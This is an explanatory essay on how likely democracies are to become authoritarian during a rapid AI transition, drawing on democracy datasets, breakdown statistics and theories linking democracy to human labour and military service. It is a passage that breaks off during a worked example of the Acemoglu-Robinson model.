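# How likely a democracy is to become authoritarian during an AI transition, and how one-person control of powerful AI compares with shared control

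## What is being asked, and how to put a number on it

Every government depends on the cooperation of many people. A ruler needs soldiers and police officers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out, and workers whose output pays for the state. Any of them can refuse, and a ruler who expects refusal holds back. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could remove the need for these people by doing their work. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Until now, a project that large has needed enough people who thought it was good, or at least tolerable. A small group with a large AI workforce would not need to persuade anyone else to take part.

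The first question is how likely a given democracy is to become authoritarian while AI develops rapidly. The answer is a probability, so it needs a defined event, a period and a stated set of countries. Two people can give very different figures just because they have different events, periods or countries in mind. The second question is whether one-person or distributed control of powerful AI would turn out worse. Under one-person control, a single human commands the most powerful AI and no person or institution can overrule them. Under distributed control, many people or institutions hold powerful AI, or must agree on its use, so that none can impose its will alone. We have to compare the two using history, psychology and strategic argument.

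### What counts as a breakdown

The shortest definition of democracy in common use is political scientist Adam Przeworski's "a system in which parties lose elections" (quoted by Roberts, Bunce and colleagues in *Global Challenges to Democracy*). Most datasets use stricter definitions. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg, collects ratings from over 4,200 scholars and other country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to sort countries into four types. An electoral democracy has free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, parties that can form and compete, a reasonably level playing field in speech and media, and elected officials who actually hold power. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equality before the law. An electoral autocracy holds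 multiparty elections that fall short of the standards for an electoral democracy, and a closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. Authoritarian rule covers both kinds of autocracy.

Backsliding is a decline in democratic quality that starts in a democracy. It ends in democratic breakdown if the country becomes an autocracy, meaning it no longer chooses its government in free and fair elections. Many countries backslide without breaking down. In 2025 the United States lost 24 percent of its score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index and dropped from 20th to 51st among 179 countries, according to the University of Gothenburg. The legislature's power to check the president fell the most. Nord and colleagues reclassified the country from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, though within the margin of error it could still be a liberal one. They found its elections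 largely unaffected so far.

Hungary is harder to classify. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010. It used that majority to narrow the constitutional court's jurisdiction, take over the election commission, write a new constitution and redraw electoral districts, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) recounts in *Hungary After Orbán*. By one estimate, the party came to control about 80 percent of the country's media, directly or indirectly. Nord and colleagues classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, and not as a borderline one. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave it 65 out of 100 and rated it "Partly Free". *BTI 2026 Country Report Hungary*, from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), described the general elections since 2014 as "free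 but not fair".

Then Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026. The opposition party Tisza took 71 percent of the seats, and its leader, Péter Magyar, became prime minister on 9 May. In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) judged that by September the new government was working energetically to rebuild Hungarian democracy, despite occasional stumbles.

Hungary's democracy never broke down by Przeworski's test, because the governing party lost an election and left office. V-Dem's test puts the breakdown before the vote, which means the opposition won inside an autocracy. International observers found "no level playing field" even in the election that Orbán lost, which favours V-Dem's stricter reading. Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, still classes Orbán's Hungary as an electoral autocracy and concludes that such regimes are more vulnerable than they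 look, while CSIS reports that other analysts now question whether that label was right. Przeworski's test is also less practical because it gives a clear answer only once a government loses, so it could not have settled whether Hungary was a democracy on 11 April, the day before the vote.

The choice of threshold also changes how many countries count as democracies. Nord and colleagues count 87 at the end of 2025, or anywhere from 74 to 95 after allowing for measurement error. Freedom House counts 106 electoral democracies for the same year, as Democracy Without Borders reports, though some of the gap may be due to coverage, since Freedom House covers 195 countries. Our World in Data's *Democracy data* (2022) compares seven leading datasets and finds that they agree on clear cases such as Norway and North Korea but sometimes differ widely on others, such as present-day Nigeria. Some of the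 disagreement is about method. Critics cited by Roberts and colleagues suspect that expert raters have become stricter over time, which would make some of the measured decline an artefact. A forecast of democratic breakdown therefore means little unless it names the dataset that will be used to judge it.

Democracies that break down sometimes recover. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, cites a study of attempted recoveries between 1900 and 2023, in which 33 of 39 democracies that had fully broken down became democracies again. The study covers only countries that had started to recover, so the figure overstates the prospects of broken democracies in general. Scheppele also cites work finding that 90 percent of such turnarounds in the last thirty years were followed by another autocratic episode within five years. Much of the worry about AI concerns lock-in,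 a situation that the people living under it can no longer change. The historical record is mostly evidence about the probability of breakdown, which is different from the probability of lock-in.

### Three routes

In a sudden coup, a group seizes the state by force or the threat of it, as Myanmar's army did in 2021. In an executive takeover, an elected leader removes the checks on their own power, either over years, as Orbán did, or all at once, as Tunisia's president did. Political scientists call the sudden kind a self-coup. Democracy can also end less visibly, when elections continue but no longer decide anything.

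AI could help any of these happen. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of a state by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. A democracy could also become authoritarian without a seizure. 80,000 Hours argues that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more, pay more tax and rebel less. Governments would lose that reason if AI companies supplied most of their revenue. Change might also come so fast that elections every few years had little effect on it.

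A country on this route could pass Przeworski's test indefinitely, because parties would still regularly lose elections. It would fail V-Dem's definition, which requires that elected officials actually hold power. It is less certain to fail in the published data, because experts would have to notice that power had moved while the visible institutions stayed in place.

### The AI transition in late 2026

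The AI transition is the period, lasting years to a few decades, in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most economically and militarily important work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that it could be short. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year, while by their estimate the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. This hardly affects combined research effort while AI's share is small, but once AI's contribution rivals that of humans, the total grows much faster. They then expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, though they acknowledge that fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments would speed up less.

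Political institutions would not speed up as much as technology. At ten times the historical pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to 31 hours, and a four-year term of office would include forty years of technical change. Courts and legislatures that can restrain a leader over several years might have only months to do it.

By recent measurements, AI is quickly taking on longer pieces of work. The evaluator METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On largely software tasks, this was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours, with the length doubling about every 3.6 months. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and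 counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 percent. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Both measures cover work that people do at a computer, so they are little evidence of whether AI could police a city or hold territory, which a ruler without human supporters would also need it to do.

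### One country, any country, the leading country

Discussions of the risk often treat three events as one: democracy breaking down in a particular country, in at least one country anywhere, and in the country with the most advanced AI. The probabilities of these events can be very different.

For a named country the starting point is the hazard, h, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A democracy gets through one year with probability 1 − h. If the hazard stays constant, it gets through n years with probability (1 − h)^n, and the probability that it breaks down at some point in those years is

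1 − (1 − h)^n

If the hazard were 0.5 percent a year, a hypothetical figure, the formula would give a probability of 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9 percent, over ten years and about 14 percent over thirty. Estimates of the real hazard vary enormously with the method. Przeworski once used national income to estimate the odds for the United States at 1 in 1.8 million country-years, a figure that Roberts and colleagues quote but doubt.

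Assuming a constant hazard is a weak point, because the concern about AI is that the hazard will rise. Multiplying the survival probabilities year by year allows the hazard to vary. If the hazard were 0.5 percent a year for five years and 5 percent a year for the next five, the probability of the democracy becoming authoritarian within ten years would be about 25 percent. Past data can inform the lower figure, but the higher one has to come from an argument about what AI changes.

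If thirty democracies each have the invented hazard of 0.5 percent a year, there are 300 chances of breakdown over ten years. If breakdowns are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78 percent. So two people may agree even if one expects some democracy to fall within the decade and the other considers any particular democracy about 95 percent safe.

The 78 percent figure assumes that each democracy's risk is independent of the others', but even without AI, democracies decline in waves. Nord and colleagues count 12 countries moving in an autocratic direction in 2005 and 44 in 2025. AI would be another shared cause. Many governments may buy systems from the same few companies, automation would weaken workers' bargaining power in many countries at once, and a takeover method that succeeded in one country would attract imitators in others.

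A second invented example shows how a shared cause changes these probabilities. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI makes takeovers easy everywhere, in which case each of the thirty democracies has a 40 percent chance of breaking down within ten years. Otherwise each has a 1 percent chance. Any single country's probability is still 4.9 percent (0.1 × 40 percent plus 0.9 × 1 percent). Someone who used that rate and treated the countries as independent would calculate a 78 percent chance of at least one breakdown and about a one in a million chance of ten or more. The actual chances in this example are about 33 percent and 8 percent, because the breakdowns are concentrated in the case where AI makes takeovers easy.

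The average risk across democracies is the wrong number to use for the country that leads in AI, which in late 2026 is the United States. It is rich and its democracy is old, which suggests a lower risk, since breakdowns in affluent societies have been rare. But it is also backsliding quickly, and its leaders would be among the first to have AI that could replace soldiers and officials, both of which suggest a higher risk. There is no formula for combining these factors.

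A democratic breakdown would also have different consequences in the United States than in Hungary. Hungary belonged to the European Union, whose court ruled against some of Orbán's laws and whose institutions froze funds his government relied on. No outside body has comparable power over the United States, and a breakdown there is more likely than one anywhere else to put the most powerful AI under one person's control. If the lead in AI passed to China, which V-Dem classes as a closed autocracy, an authoritarian government would control the most powerful AI without any democracy having broken down.

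## How often democracies have broken down

### Rich and old democracies

Based on past experience, democracy in a country like the United States is very safe. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Daniel Treisman of the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated that by 2016 the annual probability of a US breakdown was less than 1 in 3,000. If it stayed at 1 in 3,000, the probability of a breakdown would be about 0.3 percent over ten years and 1 percent over thirty. The same method put the risk 78 times higher in Germany in 1932, the year before Hitler took power, and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972, the year before General Pinochet's coup.

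Treisman repeated the exercise at greater length in *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), using data from Polity, the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy, V-Dem and Freedom House. Polity goes back to the early nineteenth century and scores countries from −10 to +10, with a score of 6 or more counting as a democracy. The Lexical Index records whether a country holds competitive elections in which nearly all adults can vote. He fitted a survival model to each dataset, which estimates how the hazard depends on a country's characteristics and on how long it has already been a democracy. The Polity version uses 3,656 country-years.

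Income is one of the strongest predictors of democratic breakdown. In the Polity data, doubling a country's income per person cuts the hazard of breakdown by about a third, and each extra percentage point of economic growth cuts it by 8 percent. Long experience of democracy also protects a country, while each earlier breakdown makes another about four times as likely. Democratic neighbours seem to help, though not in every dataset. Inequality did not predict breakdown, although many theorists consider it dangerous to democracy.

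Treisman tested the model on years he had held back. Using V-Dem data up to 2017, he listed the 20 liberal democracies and the 20 electoral democracies at highest risk. The lists included all four liberal democracies that lost that status in 2019 and 2020, and four of the seven electoral democracies that became autocracies. This is good evidence that the model ranks countries roughly correctly, but much weaker evidence that the tiny probabilities for the safest countries are correct.

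Treisman's estimates for the United States differ widely between datasets. The ten-year and thirty-year figures below assume that the hazard stays constant.

| Dataset | Event | Hazard per year | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House | Loses its "Free" rating | 0.6% | 5.8% | 16.5% |
| V-Dem | Becomes an autocracy | 0.07% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Polity | Score falls below 6 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
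| Lexical Index | Stops being an electoral democracy | 0.00002% | 0.0002% | 0.0006% |

The highest hazard is 30,000 times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because the estimates cover different events, and a country can lose its "Free" rating well before it becomes authoritarian. The data also provide little evidence about hazards this small. Leaving aside foreign occupations, no democracy in Treisman's data had failed with an income above about $26,000 per person or after more than 52 years. The United States had an income of $55,000 per person and, by Polity's count, 218 years of democracy. Its estimated hazard therefore comes from extending a curve that Treisman fitted to the failures of poorer and younger democracies.

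The Polity estimate, which uses data for 2018, put the probability that the United States would stop being a democracy at 1 in 2,500 a year. In 2020 Polity's researchers classified the country as no longer a democracy. Treisman argues that this broke Polity's own rules, though he allows that a very rare event may have happened. If the classification was right, the estimate was probably too low, since the event happened within two years.

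In the published version of the paper, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Treisman was slightly more cautious about the world as a whole, calling the fear of a global slide into autocracy "premature" where the draft had called it "exaggerated". He still described the probability of a US breakdown as extremely low.

### One in a billion

Treisman's result builds on a 1997 observation by Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in the mid-1970s. Przeworski (2021), in *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, found that since 1997, 40 democracies above that income had lived through a combined total of about 1,300 years, and only Thailand's had collapsed, at an income barely above Argentina's. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, add a second case, Turkey, which was 70 percent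 richer than Argentina had been. Two failures in about 1,300 years is a risk of roughly 0.15 percent a year, or 1.5 percent over ten years.

Przeworski's other predictor is how often power has changed hands at elections. He analysed around 3,000 elections held since 1788, according to LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*. About half of all unbroken runs of elections ended unconstitutionally before power had changed hands once. Of the runs that reached one change of party, fewer than a fifth ended unconstitutionally before a second, and of those that reached six changes, only 4 percent did so before a seventh. None of the 18 runs with more than six changes ended unconstitutionally, and the United States has had 22 changes.

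Przeworski (2020) used this pattern in *The American Exceptionalism* to estimate the probability of a US breakdown at 1 in 1.6 million elections. A few months later, he estimated it at around 1 in a billion, using a model that also included income. Andrew Little, another political scientist, used the same two predictors to argue that a US breakdown would "almost certainly not happen".

Skeptonomics' blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* makes two statistical objections to such confidence. First, these are single best estimates with no allowance for error. When an event is very rare, its true probability can be far higher than the estimate but only slightly lower, because it cannot be below zero. Second, country-years are not independent. One president usually governs for at least four years, and one recession can hit dozens of countries, so a thousand country-years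 contain much less information than a thousand separate trials.

Democracies at least 50 years old had lived through 1,076 country-years without a breakdown. To estimate their risk, the post uses a standard rule for events that have never happened, which gives the probability as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of trials. The risk is about 0.1 percent a year if every year is a separate trial, and 3.7 percent if each of the 25 countries counts as only one. The post rejects both extremes and settles on 0.2 to 1 percent a year, or about 2 to 10 percent over ten years. That range amounts to treating the record as 100 to 500 independent trials, which is a guess. But the objections are sound, and data on a hundred or so democracies cannot justify an estimate of one in a million, let alone one in a billion.

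By then Przeworski also had doubts about his model. In January 2021, after the losing candidate refused to concede, a crowd invaded the US Congress on the day it was to ratify the result. Przeworski could find no similar event in any rich democracy with a long history of peaceful handovers. He suspected that his model lacked a variable, probably political polarisation. He argued that parties accept defeat only if they don't have too much to lose, and polarisation gives them more to lose.

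### Democracies already in decline

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) separates how often democracies start to decline from how often a decline ends in breakdown, which a single breakdown rate combines. The paper uses V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. An episode of decline begins when the score drops by at least 0.01 in one year, and it counts only if the total drop reaches 0.10. It ends when the score recovers or stops falling for several years.

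Researchers found 96 episodes of decline in 64 democracies between 1900 and 2019. In any given year, a democracy that was not already declining had about a 2 percent chance of starting to decline. By the end of 2019, 84 of the episodes had finished, and only 19 of those (23 percent) had stopped short of breakdown. The 96 episodes took up 516 country-years, so a declining democracy had roughly a one in eight chance of breaking down each year.

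Richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but Boese and colleagues found no sign that income helped a country once a decline was under way. Strong courts and long experience of democracy were associated with better odds at both stages. Strong legislatures made no detectable difference at either stage.

As a rich, old democracy, the United States has a 0.3 percent chance of breaking down within ten years by Treisman's earlier estimate. But V-Dem counts it as a democracy in decline since 2024, and 77 percent of finished declines ended in breakdown. Declines lasted about five years on average, so most of that risk would fall within the same ten years.

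Treisman's models already include the country's current democracy score, so adding it does not close the gap. By his V-Dem coefficients, a fall of 0.1 on the electoral index multiplies the hazard by less than four, which would bring the US figure to about 2.5 percent over ten years. The much higher figure comes from treating a falling score as a sign that it will keep falling.

Neither group is a good match for the United States. Treisman found that 73 percent of breakdowns in the Polity data, and 65 percent in V-Dem's, were in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000. So few rich democracies have gone into decline that Boese and colleagues could easily have missed a protective effect of income. On the other hand, Treisman's estimate doesn't take into account what has happened since 2024.

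One way to combine the two is to take a weighted average. For example, giving 20 percent weight to the record of declining democracies and 80 percent to Treisman's estimate produces a result of about 16 percent, nearly all of it from the declining democracies. Refining the estimate for rich, old democracies would hardly change the result. It depends mainly on how much weight to give the decline, which the data do not settle.

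### Declines that reversed

Later V-Dem research seems more hopeful. Nord and Lindberg (2025) counted 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 percent of the declines that had ended, but in 46 percent of all 99, it broke down and then recovered. The same decline can count towards both figures. Bolivia's democracy, for example, broke down in 2019, and V-Dem classed the country as a democracy again in 2021.

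In Nord and Lindberg's figures for 1994 to 2023, democracy broke down in 40 of the 49 finished episodes and later returned in 54 percent of the breakdown cases. As a rough estimate, then, democracy broke down and had not returned by 2023 in a little over a third of the episodes.

Other recovery rates are higher because of how researchers choose the cases. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) study turnarounds, which they define as declines closely followed by a linked period of democratisation. This excludes countries that become autocracies and stay that way. The figure Scheppele cites is high for the same reason. Many turnarounds also do not involve democracies. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out that 36 of the 68 cases between 1900 and 2022 in which a country returned to roughly its earlier score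 began and ended as autocracies.

Recoveries have also become less durable. Before 1994, about 82 percent of returns to democracy lasted at least five years. Bianchi and colleagues found only two later ones that did, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year. They attribute this partly to loyalists of the old government who remain in courts and agencies, where they can block reform, and partly to leaders who win office by opposing an autocrat but often keep the powers they inherit. In Zambia, President Hakainde Hichilema's government replaced a more authoritarian one in 2021 but has since restricted opposition parties.

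For the question of lock-in, this record is mixed. Recent autocracies have often failed to last, but so have the democracies that replaced them.

### Are democracies sturdier than they look?

Brownlee and Miao were much more optimistic about backsliding than Boese and colleagues. They studied 5,563 country-years between 1920 and 2019 and estimated a democracy's chance of surviving for twenty years at different levels of income per person, leaving out income from oil and minerals. At $1,000 the chance is slightly better than one in three. It rises to 60 percent at $5,000, 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000. The last figure means a risk of breakdown of about 0.15 percent a year, the same as the rough estimate from Przeworski's rich democracies.

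They also found that 8 of the 30 countries that backslid between 2000 and 2019 broke down, or 27 percent. Boese and colleagues found a breakdown rate of 77 percent, even though both teams used V-Dem scores to identify declines.

Much of the difference comes from how the studies define and count declines. Boese and colleagues counted the breakdown itself as part of the decline, so Mali's 2012 military coup, which made the country's score collapse, counted as a decline that ended in breakdown. Brownlee and Miao looked for backsliding before the breakdown and found none in 20 of their 28 breakdowns. They also counted countries still backsliding in 2019 as survivors, while Boese and colleagues left unfinished episodes out of the rate.

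For a democracy in gradual decline, 77 percent is probably too high because it includes sudden coups. But 27 percent is probably too low because some of the survivors might still break down. Yascha Mounk made the second point in his reply to Brownlee and Miao, *The Danger Is Real* (2022), where he accused them of "prematurely declaring Hungary and the United States examples" of survival.

Events since then have given each side some support. Brownlee and Miao expected undramatic endings for Orbán in Hungary, Narendra Modi in India, Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Jarosław Kaczyński in Poland, all of whom had broken democratic norms. Bolsonaro, Kaczyński's party and Orbán have since lost elections. But V-Dem had classed Hungary as an autocracy well before Orbán lost, and the United States began a second, steeper decline after appearing to survive the first. In January 2025, Nord and Lindberg still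 listed the United States among the democracies that had stopped short of breakdown.

Kaufman (2025) takes a position between these two views. He agrees that the collapse of democracies has been far from catastrophic, but argues that studies of collapse miss a much larger number of episodes in which democracies backslide without collapsing.

### Is the decline partly a measurement effect?

The findings above that use V-Dem's scores depend on expert judgement. Andrew Little and Anne Meng tested whether the recent global decline also appears in objective indicators, such as whether governments lose elections, and found little sign of it. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agrees with them that leaders around the world have not become better at entrenching themselves. When Little and Meng weighted countries by population, the objective indicators did fall somewhat,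 but Treisman notes that China and India account for all of that fall, and China was never a democracy.

Levitsky and Way (2024), in *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, accept that all the major indices rest largely on subjective assessments, though they consider V-Dem's scores mostly accurate. Treisman's work also suggests that the choice of dataset matters. He fitted models to data up to 1999, using only income and state capacity, and predicted how many democracies would fail from 2000 to 2018. Polity recorded 22 failures, exactly as predicted, and the Freedom House and Lexical Index totals were also close to the predictions. V-Dem recorded 40 failures, while the model predicted 19. Adding growth and each country's democratic history raised the prediction to 46, so the excess does not prove that V-Dem's raters were biased.

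Objective indicators, by contrast, can miss real damage. If a legislature stops investigating the president, election results won't reflect it until much later, if at all. In the United States, simple counts do show some of what V-Dem's experts rated. In 2025, President Donald Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all of them minor. Little and Meng's finding gives good reason to doubt that democracy is collapsing worldwide, but much less reason to doubt a large, sudden change in one country.

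### The 2026 ratings

V-Dem and Freedom House agree that democracy in the United States declined in 2025 but disagree about how much. The country's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline of that size took Orbán more than four years, and Modi and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan about a decade. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lowered the country from 84 to 81 out of 100 and still rates it "Free". That is its lowest score in ratings that go back to 1972, Hürriyet Daily News reports, and puts it level with South Africa. It has lost 12 points since 2005, and Freedom House found larger losses among "Free" countries only in Nauru and Bulgaria.

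Some other assessments are harsher. Nord and colleagues cite Levitsky as saying that the United States now has some type of authoritarian government, though he has defended the resilience of democracies elsewhere.

V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, so its 2025 score still reflects the 2024 vote, which they considered free and fair. The score could not have fallen much further in 2025, whatever happened to the electoral system. The 2026 ratings will take into account how the November 2026 midterm elections are conducted.

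The odds also depend on which institutions have weakened. V-Dem's measure of the legislature's power over the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while its measure for the courts fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Boese and colleagues found that strong courts are associated with a democracy surviving a decline, but strong legislatures are not. By that finding, the courts, which have weakened less, matter more, although their measure is now at its lowest since 1900.

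V-Dem has also reclassified India, Indonesia and Mexico from democracies to electoral autocracies, though the last two are close enough to the threshold that they could still be democracies. It classes Brazil as an electoral democracy that is recovering. This year's report added the United Kingdom and Italy to the list of declining countries, and Freedom House also singles out Italy for one of the largest declines among "Free" countries. Because India's democracy has already broken down by V-Dem's measure, a forecaster using its data cannot ask whether that will happen during the AI transition.

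Worldwide, V-Dem finds more erosion within democracies than outright loss of them. The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, while the total number of democracies fell from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87. Freedom House's count of electoral democracies did not change in 2025, according to Democracy Without Borders, though political rights and civil liberties declined in 54 countries and improved in 35.

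### No past case had advanced AI

As Treisman acknowledges, past rates predict future ones only if their causes stay the same. In the Polity data, coups account for 44 percent of breakdowns, elected leaders who dismantled democracy for 49 percent, and foreign invasions for 8 percent. None of the people who took power in these ways had AI that could replace their human supporters. Breakdowns are rare in rich, old democracies, perhaps partly because soldiers and officials often refused to help, or because leaders expected them to refuse and did not try. The data cannot show how much of this protection would remain if AI replaced those soldiers and officials.

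Przeworski uses an example from climate science to show how past observations can become useless for prediction. A mechanism that has kept temperatures stable for thousands of years can fail once the temperature passes some limit. A model of democratic survival could fail in the same way if AI removed the need for human supporters.

The standard predictors might even show the risk of breakdown falling when AI is raising it. If AI raised economic growth by 20 percentage points a year, the estimated hazard of breakdown in Treisman's Polity model would fall by about four-fifths, and rising incomes would lower it further. Yet AI could bring that growth by making workers unnecessary. Brownlee and Miao left oil and mineral revenue out of their measure of income because such wealth does not protect democracy in the same way. We cannot tell from historical data whether income from AI would protect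 democracy as industrial wealth has or be more like oil wealth, which has not.

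## Theories of why democracy exists, and what automation would do to them

According to most theories, rulers came to share power because they needed something that ordinary people could withhold, such as work, military service, taxes or obedience. If these theories are right, automation would make democracy less secure even without anyone trying to end it.

### Garfinkel's forecast

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel predicts in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries. He begins by noting that nearly all states were dictatorships from the time states first emerged, about five thousand years ago, until the last two centuries. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of hundred years, but states with democratic features tended to lose them as they expanded or fell under the influence of larger neighbours.

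Garfinkel next argues that social trends lasting a century or two have often reversed. Witch-hunting took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Other trends have lasted much longer, including the spread of Christianity and Islam and the rise of states. He concludes that democracy's two centuries of growth are no reason for strong optimism about its future. But he doesn't count how many such trends reversed and how many continued, so we can't derive a probability from this argument.

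For the last step, the causes of democracy, Garfinkel relies mainly on the framework in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by the political economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Before industrialisation, elites mostly owned land, which a democratic majority could easily divide up. Industrial elites had less to fear from voters, because factories are harder to divide and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere. They also gained from some of what voters wanted, such as schools that produced better workers. Meanwhile, refusing reform became more dangerous for them, because people had crowded into cities, armies needed mass recruitment and unrest could disrupt long supply chains.

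Full automation would reverse most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing if machines did the work and the fighting, and automated policing could make protest much less threatening. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments, and schooling the population would no longer make the economy grow. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and automation in which conditions happen to suit democracy.

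He sees "something like a 4-in-5 chance" that in a thousand years proper democracies will govern a "substantially lower" share of people than they do now. The estimate applies only if individual people then "still at least sort of exist", number at least a million and largely govern themselves. He counts a democracy as proper if a large portion of the population votes, the votes count more or less equally, and elections at least indirectly decide who holds the most important offices.

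Garfinkel told readers not to treat the figure as rigorously thought through. It covers futures in which AI has transformed society and futures in which it hasn't, and he had not worked out how likely each was. The automation argument applies only to futures of the first kind. The figure leaves out human extinction and any future in which people no longer govern themselves. The whole decline could also happen in one decade or not begin for nine centuries, so the figure cannot be converted into a probability for the AI transition.

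### Strikes, armies and taxes

Strikes give workers power because they impose losses. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* traces this power to industrialisation, which brought many workers together in cities and in organisations that the economy depended on. If most production needed only computers, energy and machines, a general strike would cause little loss and a government could wait it out.

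A small group of strikers can have a large effect if they are hard to replace. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of Venezuela, where President Hugo Chávez had won a large majority and closely controlled the rewriting of the constitution. Starting in December 2002, his opponents, including managers of the state oil company, crippled the economy for two months. An economy that is 90 percent automated might be just as vulnerable to a strike if the remaining 10 percent of the work were essential, so workers could keep a good deal of leverage until late in the AI transition. But that leverage might be held by only a few thousand people who maintain chips and power plants, and a government could buy their loyalty for much less than a whole population's.

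Military service gave ordinary people similar leverage over rulers. Most European laws granting universal suffrage were passed around the time of major wars, as Moritz von Knebel (2026) notes in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arise and last. Leaders found it easier to raise large armies if they offered political rights in return. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on military technology, applies the argument to earlier periods. Armoured horsemen needed long training and expensive equipment, which suited aristocracies, but guns later made large numbers of ordinary men more useful in war.

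Weapons alone cannot explain why democracy exists. One reader of the essay points out that pikes and gunpowder had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, some three centuries before democracy began to spread. Another says that Athens relied on well-trained heavy infantry rather than masses of interchangeable recruits.

Soldiers can also refuse to act against their own people. In December 1989 the Romanian government ordered its army to suppress demonstrators, and the army joined them instead. Six months earlier, Chinese troops had obeyed and crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. If automated forces replaced soldiers and obeyed whoever gave the orders, an army could no longer side with demonstrators as Romania's did.

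Commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagree about whether robots could hold a country. One argues that no number of robots could protect mines and factories from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel it. Another replies that the ruler would need to secure only the sites that produce more robots and goods. The answer depends on whether the ruler still needs people's work, because a ruler who needs only the land and the machines might be willing to drive the people out.

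Rulers have also needed people's money, above all for war. Von Knebel says that governments that raised taxes to pay for armies faced demands for the vote in return. A government funded mainly by AI companies would have to bargain only with those companies.

### Why an elite would give up power

The best developed of these explanations is that elites grant democracy because they fear revolt. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform, he reportedly said that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson ask why an elite that fears revolt would ever give people the vote, rather than share some of its wealth and keep control of the state.

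They argue that a war or a depression gives the majority a brief opportunity to revolt. The elite can promise redistribution, but everyone knows it could break that promise once the danger has passed. The vote is much harder to take back, so people believe the elite when it offers that instead.

In the simplest version of their model, a rich elite governs and everyone else can revolt. The elite acts first and can repress, promise redistribution or give people the vote.

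- A revolt always succeeds unless the elite represses. It destroys a share μ of national income, and the rebels divide the rest.
- Repression always succeeds too, but destroys a share κ of everyone's income.
- The elite keeps a promise of redistribution with probability p. Otherwise it cancels the tax.
- In a democracy, the majority sets the tax rate it likes best, and the government divides the revenue equally among everyone.

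Revolt is tempting only if the share of national income that goes to the rich (θ) is larger than the share a revolt would destroy (μ). Otherwise, the elite can stay in power without doing anything.

If revolt is tempting, the elite looks for the cheapest concession that would prevent it. Redistribution is cheaper than democracy, so the elite prefers it wherever people would find the promise good enough. It then compares that concession with repression. Where only the vote would do, the elite represses if

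κ < [τ(y − ȳ) + C(τ)ȳ] / y

y is the income of a rich person, ȳ is the average income, τ is the tax rate that the majority would choose, and C(τ) is the share of national income wasted by taxing at that rate. The right-hand side is the fraction of their income that the rich would lose in a democracy. The elite represses if repression would cost it less than democracy would, and otherwise democratises. If neither promises nor extending the vote would prevent a revolt, the elite represses whatever the cost.

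### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a country of 100 people has a total income of $10 million. Ten rich people, the elite, earn $550,000 each, and the other 90 earn $50,000 each. A revolt would destroy 46 percent of national income, and repression would destroy 60 percent. The elite has a 50 percent chance of keeping a promise. Taxation wastes a share of national income equal to half the square of the tax rate, so the majority prefers a rate of 50 percent.

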